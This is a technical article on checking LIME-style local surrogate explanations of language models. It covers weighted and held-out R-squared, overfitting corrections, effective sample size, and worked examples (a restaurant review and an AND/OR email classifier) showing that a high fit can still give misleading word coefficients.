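# Weighted R-squared and coefficient stability as checks on local surrogate explanations of language models

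## What a local surrogate explanation of a language model is

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. The simple model is usually a weighted linear regression. An analyst alters one prompt many times, records how the language model's output changes, and fits the regression to the results. Its coefficients estimate how much each word, sentence or stated factor in the prompt influenced the output. The analyst only has to send prompts to the model, without access to its internals, so the method also works on commercial models that return only text.

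The result is a short, easy-to-read list of words or phrases, each with a number beside it. It is much harder to tell whether the list is right, because the true influences are not available for comparison. Practitioners instead rely on how well the regression fits and how closely its coefficients agree when they run the procedure again.

### The procedure on one short prompt

Suppose someone asks a language model whether the restaurant review "Slow service, cold soup, charming waiter" is positive or negative. The model leans towards "negative", and they want to know which part of the review is responsible.

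The analyst first chooses the features, which are the units to alter. Each feature will receive a coefficient. The features could be single words, but the three phrases are more natural here. The instruction at the top of the prompt stays unchanged because the analyst isn't studying its influence.

The analyst next chooses masks, which are lists of ones and zeros with one entry for each feature. A one keeps the feature, and a zero removes or replaces it. The mask 1 0 1 keeps the service and the waiter and drops the soup. Three features give only eight masks, so the analyst can try all of them except the one that leaves the review empty. Thirty words would give more than a billion, so the analyst would have to draw masks at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the standard software does this. The software picks how many distinct words to delete,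 with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. It removes every occurrence of a deleted word.

The analyst applies each mask to the prompt, sends the altered prompt to the model, and converts the answer to a numerical output score for the regression. In this example, the score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "positive".

Altered prompts close to the original should count for more than distant ones, and each therefore gets a kernel weight. In the standard software for text the weight is

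$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad D_i=1-\sqrt{k_i/d},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of features that mask $i$ keeps, $d$ is the number of features, and $\nu$ is the kernel width, which fixes how fast the weight falls. The weight thus depends only on how many features are missing, whichever they are. With the default width of 0.25, the review gives the following records. The output scores are made-up numbers.

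| Review as sent | Mask | Kernel weight | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow service, cold soup, charming waiter | 1 1 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Cold soup, charming waiter | 0 1 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Slow service, charming waiter | 1 0 1 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Slow service, cold soup | 1 1 0 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Slow service | 1 0 0 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Cold soup | 0 1 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Charming waiter | 0 0 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

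What remains is the regression, which finds the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of masks, and $z_{ij}$ is the entry of mask $i$ for feature $j$, either one or zero. The output score for mask $i$ is $y_i$, and $\pi_i$ is its kernel weight. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the score the surrogate predicts when every feature is removed, and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. The last term penalizes large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard software uses $\lambda=1$ and 5,000 masks. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that, with these settings and a document of a few dozen distinct words, the penalty is negligible compared with the first term. With only fifty masks, the same penalty pulls every coefficient noticeably towards zero.

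With the penalty set to zero, fitting the seven records gives an intercept of 0.39 and coefficients of −0.18 for "slow service", −0.26 for "cold soup" and +0.36 for "charming waiter". A reader would conclude that "cold soup" lowered the model's output more than "slow service" did, and that "charming waiter" raised it. For the unaltered review, the surrogate predicts 0.31, close to the model's 0.30. For "charming waiter" alone, it predicts 0.75 where the model gave 0.97, but this large error has little effect on the fit because that review has a weight of only 0.24. A different kernel width would have changed that weight and the coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they show a review in which the coefficient of one word changes sign as the width grows.

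### Where the procedure comes from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?* and named it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their general formulation allows any simple model as the surrogate. It selects the model from a class of candidates that has the smallest sum of weighted error near the input and a measure of the model's complexity. For text, they used linear models and capped the number of words that could receive a coefficient. They chose the words with a selection method called the Lasso, then set their coefficients by least squares.

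"Why Should I Trust You?" illustrates the method's practical purpose with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with religion. Word counts from the training data confirmed the problem: "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The example shows how the method can be useful, since it revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure had hidden. However, a user of a commercial language model cannot confirm such a suspicion by counting words in the training data.

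### What changes when the output is text

LIME is designed for models that return a number, take very little compute to run and give the same number every time for the same input. A generative language model may meet none of these conditions.

A language model's output is text, so it has to be turned into a number before a surrogate can predict it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, treat this as a separate design choice in MExGen, their framework for explaining summaries and answers to questions about a given text. They call a function that turns an answer into a number a "scalarizer". If the model's probabilities are available, the score can be the average log probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its original answer when given the altered prompt. If the model returns only text,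 the score has to measure how similar the new answer is to the original. MExGen's options include the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning, and the odds that one text entails the other, as estimated by a separate model trained to judge entailment. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) similarly has the surrogate predict a distance between texts.

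A likeness score does not always track what the user cares about. In an illustration of the MExGen workflow, the original answer is that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston", which scores 1.0 against itself. An altered context produces the answer that she was born in Houston, which scores only 0.4 even though the birthplace is the same. A coefficient fitted to such scores measures influence on the wording as well as on the fact.

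The choice of output score also changes how the features rank. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same summaries with six scores and compared the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For a small summarisation model on news articles, the rankings from two of the likeness scores had a correlation of 0.91, while the ranking from the log-probability score had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from the five text-based scores. None of these rankings need be wrong, since each concerns a different quantity, but "the most influential sentence" has no definite meaning until the analyst names the output score.

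Queries also take time and money. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 altered inputs in under three seconds on a laptop, but making that many calls to a large language model to explain one answer is too slow and expensive for most users. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead tie the number of masks to the number of features. They report that five or ten masks per feature can give good results, which means 100 or 200 queries for a text of twenty sentences. Their variant of LIME also removes at most two or three features per mask, so the altered texts stay close to the original. The coefficients therefore describe the effect of small deletions, not what the model would do if half the text were removed.

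Larger features also reduce the number of queries needed. MExGen starts with whole sentences and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, so the final explanation mixes units of different sizes. It assigns no coefficients to punctuation, system prompts or fixed template text, or to the question in question-answering tasks. Excluding this text is a sensible way to reduce queries, but it means the explanation cannot show any influence from the system prompt or the wording of the question.

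Finally, a language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. This adds noise to the output scores, which the regression can't distinguish from the effect of a missing phrase. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduced this noise by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and for two of their models they also fixed the random seed so that the same input would produce the same output. However, the resulting explanation describes the model under greedy decoding, while the answer a user wants explained may have come from random sampling.

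### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's output scores on altered inputs. Faithfulness is whether the explanation assigns each feature the influence it actually has on the model. An explanation can have fidelity without faithfulness, although many papers treat the two words as synonyms.

For example, suppose that every mask of the restaurant review had kept the waiter and either kept both complaints or dropped both. The model would then have received only two different reviews, the full one with a score of 0.30 and "charming waiter" with a score of 0.97. A surrogate with a coefficient of −0.67 for "slow service" and zero for "cold soup" reproduces both scores exactly, so its fidelity on these inputs is perfect. But the soup does influence the score, since the table shows that removing it alone raises the score from 0.30 to 0.55. A surrogate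 with the two coefficients swapped would also fit perfectly and be equally false.

The confusion of terms dates from the method's introduction. Ribeiro and colleagues call "local fidelity" an essential requirement and, in the same passage, explain it as being "locally faithful", meaning that the explanation corresponds to how the model behaves near the input. They also concede that no faithful linear explanation may exist where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. To address this, they propose estimating faithfulness on the altered inputs used to fit the surrogate and showing the user that estimate, which in the stricter vocabulary is an estimate of fidelity.

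"Why Should I Trust You?" tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on logistic regressions and decision trees, trained on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction could depend on more than ten words. It counted how many of the words that mattered appeared in the explanations, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent. This is real evidence of faithfulness, because the words that mattered were known independently of the fit. But the classifiers were very simple and each explanation used 15,000 altered inputs, so the result applies only by analogy to a language model queried two hundred times.

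Later papers also use "fidelity" in different senses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use "local fidelity" for how far the output score moves when they delete the top-ranked parts of a text, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, draws a different distinction, between agreement with the model and agreement with the data it learned from. Readers who see a high "fidelity" in a paper therefore have to check what was computed.

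### The two checks and the inference people draw from them

The most common check on a local surrogate is some form of R-squared. The weighted R-squared compares the surrogate's errors with the overall variation of the output scores, with each altered input counted according to its kernel weight. A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every score. The other common check is coefficient stability. The analyst repeats the explanation for the same input and model, usually with another seed (the number that starts the random draw of masks), and checks whether the coefficients keep their values, signs and order.

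Both numbers are easy to report, and recent papers draw strong conclusions from them. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) apply LIME to neural networks that detect faults in power systems and predict the energy use of buildings. They take a high local R-squared to mean that the coefficients are "good representations of how the model behaves locally". In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measure fidelity by an unweighted R-squared and write that a high value marks the explanation as "a trustworthy representation of the model's local behavior". Both papers deal with tables of data, but the measure is already used for language models too. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* reports a weighted R-squared as the fidelity of its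 explanations of generated text.

Nanduri and colleagues repeat each explanation ten times with different seeds and take a stability score near 1 as a sign that the surrogate has found a good local linear approximation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, who use their own stability score, claim only that a high value shows the explanation is robust to the randomness of LIME's sampling.

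## How to compute the weighted R-squared

The weighted R-squared compares a surrogate with the simplest possible rival, which ignores the features and predicts the same score for every altered prompt. If $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for mask $i$, and $y_i$ and $\pi_i$ are again the output score and the kernel weight, the formula is

$$R^2_w=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\bar y_w)^2},\qquad \bar y_w=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i y_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}.$$

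The weighted R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's weighted squared error to that of a baseline that always predicts the weighted mean $\bar y_w$. The baseline uses the weighted mean because it has the smallest weighted squared error of any constant. A surrogate with the same error as the baseline gets a value of 0.

Suppose a model returns the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for four masks, and the surrogate predicts 0.88, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.30. The weights sum to 2.1, and the weighted mean of the model's scores is 1.46 / 2.1 = 0.695.

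| Output score | Prediction | Kernel weight | Weighted squared error | Weighted squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.0004 | 0.0419 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0045 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0191 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0354 |

The last two columns add up to 0.0046 and 0.101, so the weighted R-squared is 1 − 0.0046 / 0.101 = 0.954. If the analyst leaves out the weights, the large error on the fourth mask counts in full and the value falls to 0.875.

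An analyst can also apply the weights to only part of the formula by mistake. Using the weighted mean but unweighted sums gives 0.908. This mistake can only raise the value above the fully unweighted R-squared, because the plain mean minimises the unweighted denominator and any other centre makes it larger. Weighting the errors but not the variation gives 0.986. Depending on the formula, R-squared for the same four predictions ranges from 0.875 to 0.986.

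The fully weighted version matches the quantity that the regression minimises, apart from any penalty. The unweighted version is also legitimate, but it measures how well the surrogate does over all the masks as drawn, including the distant ones that had little weight in the fit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit their surrogates with kernel weights but report an R-squared without them, so their fidelity figures use a different criterion from the one used to fit the surrogates.

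### What LIME's software returns

The standard LIME package returns a score with every explanation. The official documentation describes it as "the R^2 value of the returned explanation" but doesn't specify which data it is computed on. The source code, reproduced on uithub, shows that LIME scores its ridge regression (the penalised fit described earlier) on the same masks it used for the fit, with the same kernel weights. TensorWatch, a Microsoft debugging tool, contains the same function, `explain_instance_with_data()`, so the calculation also appears outside the original package.

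LIME computes the score with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. Scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._regression* uses the weights in both sums and in the mean, as in the formula above. LIME's score is therefore a correct weighted R-squared, but it is in-sample, meaning that it is computed on the same data used to fit the surrogate.

The weighted R-squared also depends on the penalty used to fit the surrogate. For the restaurant review, with its seven masks, the unpenalised surrogate has a weighted R-squared of 0.90. LIME's default penalty of 1 roughly halves all three coefficients and lowers the value to 0.68, even though the language model is unchanged.

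An automated pipeline can report a misleading R-squared when the output score never varies. Suppose the score is 1 when the model answers "positive" and 0 otherwise, and no mask changes the answer. The denominator is then zero and the R-squared has no finite value. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* replaces it by default with 1.0 if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 if they are not. A surrogate whose coefficients are all zero can therefore receive a perfect score, while an error of one part in a hundred million changes the 1.0 to 0.0. The analyst should check the spread of the output scores before looking at the R-squared.

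### How fitting inflates the value

A regression with many coefficients can match output scores by luck. Suppose the scores are pure noise, unrelated to the masks. Once the analyst subtracts their mean, $n$ scores can vary in $n-1$ independent directions. A least-squares fit with $k$ features removes all the variation in $k$ of those directions, provided that no feature duplicates others. Noise favours no direction, so on average the fit absorbs a share of

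$$E[R^2]=\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With 25 words and 32 masks, the expected R-squared of a surrogate fitted to pure noise is 25/31, or about 0.81. If the noise is normally distributed, the standard deviation across draws is about 0.10, so a value of 0.9 would not be unusual.

The noise can come from interactions between words as well as from random decoding. If the model responds to combinations of words, a sum of separate word effects can't express that part of its behaviour, and on randomly drawn masks the leftover affects the regression much like random noise.

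This problem is hard to notice with LIME's default of 5,000 masks, because 25 words would raise R-squared by only 0.005 by chance. With the five to ten masks per feature that Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest for language models, the chance level for a text of twenty sentences is between 0.10 and 0.20, which is tolerable if the reader knows about it.

Adjusted R-squared is the textbook correction:

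$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}.$$

For 25 words and 32 masks, the fraction is 31/6, so the formula multiplies the unexplained share by about 5.2. A raw value of 0.81 becomes about zero, as it should, and 0.95 becomes 0.74.

The correction assumes ordinary least squares with $k$ coefficients that the analyst chose in advance, and surrogates often break that assumption. A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients, so they fit less noise than $k$ unpenalised coefficients would, and the formula corrects too much. The usual remedy is to replace $k$ with the effective number of parameters, $\sum_j s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$, where the $s_j$ are the singular values of the mask matrix after centring and weighting, and $\lambda$ is again the penalty strength.

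Selecting features causes the opposite error. With the Lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, the number of non-zero coefficients is a fair value of $k$ for the Lasso's own fit. It is too low if the analyst then refits the surviving words by least squares, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, because those words were chosen for how well they fit the same data. When the user asks for six features or fewer, LIME's software runs a similar search by default, adding one word at a time and each time picking the word that most raises the weighted R-squared on the sampled masks. On pure noise with 32 masks, six words fixed in advance would give an R-squared of 6/31, or 0.19. The best six out of 25 would give something like 0.55, by a rough calculation that treats the words as independent. An adjustment with $k=6$ removes only a small part of that.

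The formula fails when there are more words than masks. A least-squares surrogate can then usually fit every output score exactly, so its R-squared is 1 however the model behaves. A ridge surrogate's R-squared stays a little below 1, but the fraction in the formula becomes negative and pushes the adjusted value above 1. With 40 words, 32 masks and a raw value of 0.95, the adjusted R-squared is 1.17, which is impossible for a share of variation.

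### How many masks really count

The number $n$ in these formulas treats all masks alike, while a weighted fit may rest on a few of them. A common measure of how many there really are is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, equals $n$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one mask has nearly all the weight. Ten masks of weight 1 and ninety of weight 0.05 give 14.5² / 10.225, or about 21, so the hundred queries provide about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones.

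A smaller effective sample size raises the R-squared expected by chance. If the noise is equally large at every mask and $k$ is small compared with $n_{\text{eff}}$, a weighted fit to pure noise has an expected R-squared of roughly $k/(n_{\text{eff}}-1)$. For five features and these hundred masks, that is about 0.25, compared with 0.05 if $n_{\text{eff}}$ is replaced by the number of masks. The adjusted formula should also use $n_{\text{eff}}$, although the result is still an approximation.

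LIME's default settings for text are fairly harmless in this respect. With a kernel width of 0.25 and a long text, 100 masks have an effective sample size of about 66. If the analyst narrows the width to 0.05 to make the explanation more local, the effective sample size falls to about 17. The raw R-squared may well rise at the same time, because a regression with many words and 17 effective masks can fit almost anything. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a high score may only mean that most of the generated examples have very low weights, leaving too small an area around the original to be interesting.

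### Scoring the surrogate on fresh masks

All these corrections estimate how well the surrogate would perform on masks it has not seen. The analyst can also measure this directly by querying the model on some new masks.

To compute a held-out R-squared, the analyst freezes the fitted surrogate's intercept and coefficients, then draws new masks with a different seed but the same features, replacement text and sampling scheme. The analyst excludes the unaltered prompt, which LIME always includes in the fit, and any other mask used in the fit. The analyst then runs the model on the new prompts, computes their kernel weights with the same width, and applies the same formula, using the new output scores to calculate the weighted mean. Refitting the coefficients at this stage, even slightly, would inflate the R-squared again.

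Unlike the in-sample value, the held-out value can be negative. The regression could have set every coefficient to zero and predicted the weighted mean, so it can't do worse than that constant on the masks used to fit it. On new masks, the coefficients are already fixed and can do worse. In an example included with scikit-learn's code, the true scores are 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, and the R-squared is −3.0. For the noise surrogate with 25 words and 32 masks, which scored 0.81 on its own masks, the standard formula for prediction error gives a held-out value near −5 if the features are independent and normally distributed. The value for masks of ones and zeros should be similar. A negative value means that ignoring the coefficients and predicting a constant would be more accurate on fresh masks, and it isn't a sign of a programming error.

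Holding data out takes very little programming. ELI5 sets aside 30 per cent of the altered texts, fits its surrogate to the rest, and weights the held-out texts by their similarity to the original. Its default surrogate is a classifier, so instead of an R-squared it reports the weighted share of held-out texts on which the surrogate and the model agree on the most likely label, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart their probabilities are.

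A small test set gives only a rough estimate of the weighted R-squared. If the analyst has 100 queries and holds out 30, the default width for text leaves about 20 effective masks in the test set, and one large error can change the result a lot. The analyst can estimate the uncertainty without further queries by resampling the held-out masks with replacement a thousand times and recomputing the value each time. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the masks in turn as the test set, makes fuller use of the data. But it fits a new surrogate each time, so it evaluates the fitting procedure rather than the particular coefficients reported to the reader.

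A very short prompt may have no fresh masks left. The restaurant review's seven masks, for example, are all that its design allows. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the in-sample R-squared of 0.90 is already the complete result for that design. Adjusted R-squared would lower it to 0.81 even though there is no sampling error to correct.

Even on fresh masks, the weighted R-squared depends on the choice of neighbourhood. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured the fidelity of the same LIME surrogates within different radii of the input. On a toy data set of two interlocking half-moons, the surrogates were markedly less accurate close to the input than over a wider area, because features of the model's overall behaviour had shaped them. A similar check for a prompt is to compute the held-out error separately for masks that remove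 one or two words and for masks that remove half the text.

### An absolute error beside the R-squared

R-squared is a ratio, so it hides the size of the errors. Its natural companion is the root mean squared error, or RMSE, in the units of the output score:

$$\text{RMSE}_w=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\pi_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i}}.$$

For the four masks at the start, the weighted root-mean-square error is 0.047, so the surrogate typically misses the model's probability by about five percentage points. The weighted standard deviation of the scores is 0.219, which gives an R-squared of 1 − (0.047 / 0.219)² = 0.954. On a prompt where the standard deviation is only 0.05, the same error would give an R-squared of about 0.12.

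In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu rely on RMSE alone. They compare LIME with two other methods on tabular data, and test each explanation on 50,000 new points around the case being explained. They sample these points in proportion to the kernel, so closer points appear more often and every point counts equally. Running 50,000 queries per explanation is usually impractical with a language model, but a user can still draw a smaller set of test masks in proportion to their kernel weights. An unweighted average over those masks estimates the same error as a weighted average would, without wasting queries on masks that would barely count.

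Their results also show why an absolute error should be reported with the R-squared. For a naive Bayes classifier on the Wine data, LIME's average RMSE is 0.009 at a kernel width of 0.1 and 0.848 at a width of 4. An RMSE of 0.009 alone doesn't show that the surrogate is good, because the classifier's output may hardly change so close to the input, and a constant might fit just as well. At a width of 4, the error is large enough to show that the surrogate is poor. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a constant prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. An average of 0.848 therefore means that for at least some wines the surrogate was far worse than a constant, with an R-squared well below zero.

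### What to state with the number

The report should state whether the R-squared was computed on held-out or in-sample masks, because a reader can't interpret it otherwise. The next most important details are the number of masks in the fit and in the test, their effective number, and the number of features, along with the number of candidate features if the analyst selected among them. The report should also give the formula or software function, the penalty, the output score and the kernel width.

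*s-LIME* (2022) chose the width that gave the highest R-squared over its test cases. For classifiers whose important features were known, this width was a good guide to the neighbourhood in which the explanations recovered those features, which supports using R-squared for tuning. But the highest of several R-squared values is partly due to chance, so the reported value should be computed on masks that were not used to choose the width.

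Finally, the R-squared reported with an explanation should be that of the surrogate that produced it. Nanduri and colleagues average the R-squared over all their test cases, which describes the method in general. An average of 0.9 can easily include a prompt whose surrogate reached only 0.3.

For a prompt of twenty sentences, a sufficient statement could read, "The held-out weighted R-squared was 0.79 on 60 fresh masks (effective number 40), drawn from the same design as the 200 masks used for the fit. The surrogate used all 20 features without feature selection, a ridge penalty of 1, and a kernel width of 0.25, fixed in advance. The output score was the probability of 'positive'. The weighted RMSE was 0.06, and the weighted standard deviation of the score was 0.13."

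## How an explanation can mislead although R-squared is high

A surrogate can have a high R-squared, correctly computed on fresh masks, and still mislead a reader about a word's effect. R-squared measures fit averaged over many altered prompts, but the reader usually wants to know how the model's answer to the original prompt would change if a particular word were removed. This mismatch can arise even with only two words.

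### Two words and four masks

Suppose a company uses a language model to mark customer emails as urgent, and an analyst wants to explain why it marked one of them. The analyst tests only two words, "outage" and "today", using all four possible masks with equal weight. The output score is 1 if the model answers "urgent" and 0 if it doesn't.

Two possible models both mark the original email as urgent. The AND model answers "urgent" only if the email contains both words, while the OR model answers "urgent" if it contains at least one of them.

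With four equally weighted masks, a word's least-squares coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For the AND model, the average is 0.5 with "today" and 0 without it, so the coefficient is 0.5. For the OR model, the averages are 1 and 0.5, so the coefficient is also 0.5. The coefficient for "outage" is 0.5 in both models too. Only the intercepts differ, at −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR.

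| Words kept | AND score | AND surrogate | OR score | OR surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| "outage" only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "today" only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25 for each model. In both cases one score differs from the other three, which gives a total squared variation of 0.75. The R-squared for both models is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67.

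The two models would have the same bar chart of coefficients and the same R-squared. Yet if the customer had left out "today", the AND model would no longer have marked the email as urgent, while the OR model still would have. The coefficient of "today" is 0.5 for both models because it averages the word's effect with and without "outage". In the AND model, that effect is 1 when "outage" is present and 0 when it is absent, and in the OR model the reverse is true.

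Repeating the explanation doesn't help. The analyst has used every possible mask, so none are drawn at random, and the coefficients will be identical every time as long as the model answers consistently. A held-out R-squared doesn't help either, because no masks are left to test on.

The two models differ in how the words interact. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the mask entries, the AND score is $z_1z_2$ and the OR score is $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$. A surrogate with the product $z_1z_2$ as a third feature would fit both models perfectly, and the product's coefficient would be +1 for AND and −1 for OR. The usual surrogate has no product term, so it spreads the interaction over the two words.

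The same thing happens in longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the coefficients that LIME approaches, given enough masks, when a model checks for the presence of certain words. For a long text and a very wide kernel, their formula gives each word of an AND pair or an OR pair a coefficient about 0.5 higher than that of an irrelevant word. With the default kernel width, the difference is roughly 0.63 for AND and 0.37 for OR, but a reader who sees only one of the two explanations still cannot tell which kind of model produced it.

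One of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples is a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words and a very wide kernel, the formula gives coefficients of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. The model does use these three words, so they reasonably count this as a success for LIME. But deleting any one of the three words from the review leaves the output at 1.

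### The same two words with a local kernel

An obvious reply is that equal weights are not local. LIME gives more weight to masks near the original, so suppose that the weight falls by a constant factor $w$ for each word removed. The four masks then have weights of 1, $w$, $w$ and $w^2$, which add up to $(1+w)^2$. With

$$p=\frac{1}{1+w},\qquad q=1-p,$$

their shares of the total weight are $p^2$, $pq$, $pq$ and $q^2$. These are the shares that would result from keeping each word independently with probability $p$.

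Because of this independence, each coefficient is still a difference between two averages, but the averages are now weighted. For the AND model, the weighted average score is $p$ with "today" and 0 without it, so the coefficient is $p$. For the OR model, the averages are 1 and $p$, so the coefficient is $q$.

For a least-squares fit, R-squared equals the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the scores. Each mask entry has variance $pq$, so two words with the same coefficient $b$ give predictions with variance $2b^2pq$. The AND score is 1 with share $p^2$ and has variance $p^2(1-p^2)$. The OR score is 0 with share $q^2$ and has variance $q^2(1-q^2)$. This gives

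$$R^2_{\text{AND}}=\frac{2p^3q}{p^2(1-p^2)}=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad R^2_{\text{OR}}=\frac{2q^3p}{q^2(1-q^2)}=\frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

| Share $p$ | AND coefficients | AND R-squared | OR coefficients | OR R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

At $p=0.9$, each removed word cuts the weight to a ninth. The surrogate of the AND model then has an R-squared of 0.95 and that of the OR model only 0.18, although the words, masks and weights are the same. An analyst who trusted R-squared would accept the AND explanation and reject the OR explanation. Yet both are equally close to the true effect of deleting one word from the original email. The OR coefficients are 0.1 and the true value is 0, while the AND coefficients are 0.9 and the true value is 1. The weighted root-mean-square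 error is also the same for both, at $pq=0.09$. The R-squared values differ only because the AND scores vary much more under these weights, with a standard deviation of 0.39 compared with 0.10.

The AND explanation is also misleading, despite its R-squared of 0.95. A reader who adds the two coefficients will expect the score to fall by 1.8 if both words are removed, but it can only fall by 1. The surrogate predicts −0.81 for an email with neither word. This error hardly affects R-squared because the mask that removes both words has only 1 per cent of the weight.

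The row for $p=0.1$ is the most worrying. No sensible kernel gives more weight to distant masks, but sampling masks that remove most of the text has the same effect. If each word is kept in only one mask out of ten, and the analyst weights the masks equally, the surrogate of the OR model has an R-squared of 0.95 and coefficients of 0.9. A reader would expect removing "today" to lower the score from 1 to about 0.1, but it stays at 1.

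R-squared depends on both the model and the neighbourhood. A value of 0.95 means that the model is nearly additive over a particular set of altered prompts with particular weights. A different set could give 0.18 for the same model, and both values would be correct.

### A good fit in the wrong place

With real models, the surrogate can fit well across the sampled region but badly near the input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, using random forests on tabular data. On the half-moons data mentioned earlier, LIME's decision boundaries for three widely separated points had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

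LIME's sampling caused this. For tables, it draws artificial cases from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole data set, regardless of where the case being explained lies. The kernel gives nearby cases more weight, but there are so many distant ones that they can still shape the fit. A feature that matters everywhere can therefore hide one that matters only near the case being explained.

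Laugel and colleagues measured how well the surrogate matched the forest near each case. They drew new points uniformly from a ball around the case and compared the two models' classifications using the AUC, which is 1 if the surrogate ranks every point of one class above every point of the other, and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. They tested standard LIME, LIME with a narrower kernel tuned for each data set, and their own method, which finds the nearest point that the forest classifies differently and then samples around that point. The averages for small balls were as follows.

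| Data | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel solved most of the problem on the toy data but almost none of it on the four real data sets. The last column shows that linear surrogates with much better local agreement existed, but LIME didn't find them. The test somewhat favours the boundary method because that method targets the same boundary that the AUC depends on.

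LIME for text starts from the prompt itself, but it still samples a wide region. In a long text, at the default kernel width, the masks that remove a given word carry about 30 per cent of the total weight. Since masks can only remove words, the original prompt is at a corner of the sampled region. The numbers from Laugel and colleagues don't apply to language models, but the mechanism does.

White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, come closest to directly testing whether a high R-squared guarantees useful coefficients. They looked for the smallest change to a single feature that would flip the model's classification, such as the rise in salary that would turn a refused loan into an approved one. They found the true size of this change by adjusting the feature step by step and querying the model. Then they calculated the size from the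 surrogate's equation and counted how often the two results agreed within a fixed margin.

In one experiment on census data, White and Garcez's own surrogates had an average adjusted R-squared of 0.97 and agreed with the neural network's classification 98 per cent of the time, but only 59 per cent of the calculated changes were within the margin. For LIME on credit-card data, the adjusted R-squared averaged about 0.7 and the classifications agreed in over 94 per cent of cases, but only 12 per cent of the calculated changes were within the margin. This was partly because LIME's prediction for the original case was off by 8 percentage points on average, which shifts every later calculation. White and Garcez conclude that the sampled cases sometimes fail to represent the regions that matter most for the explanation.

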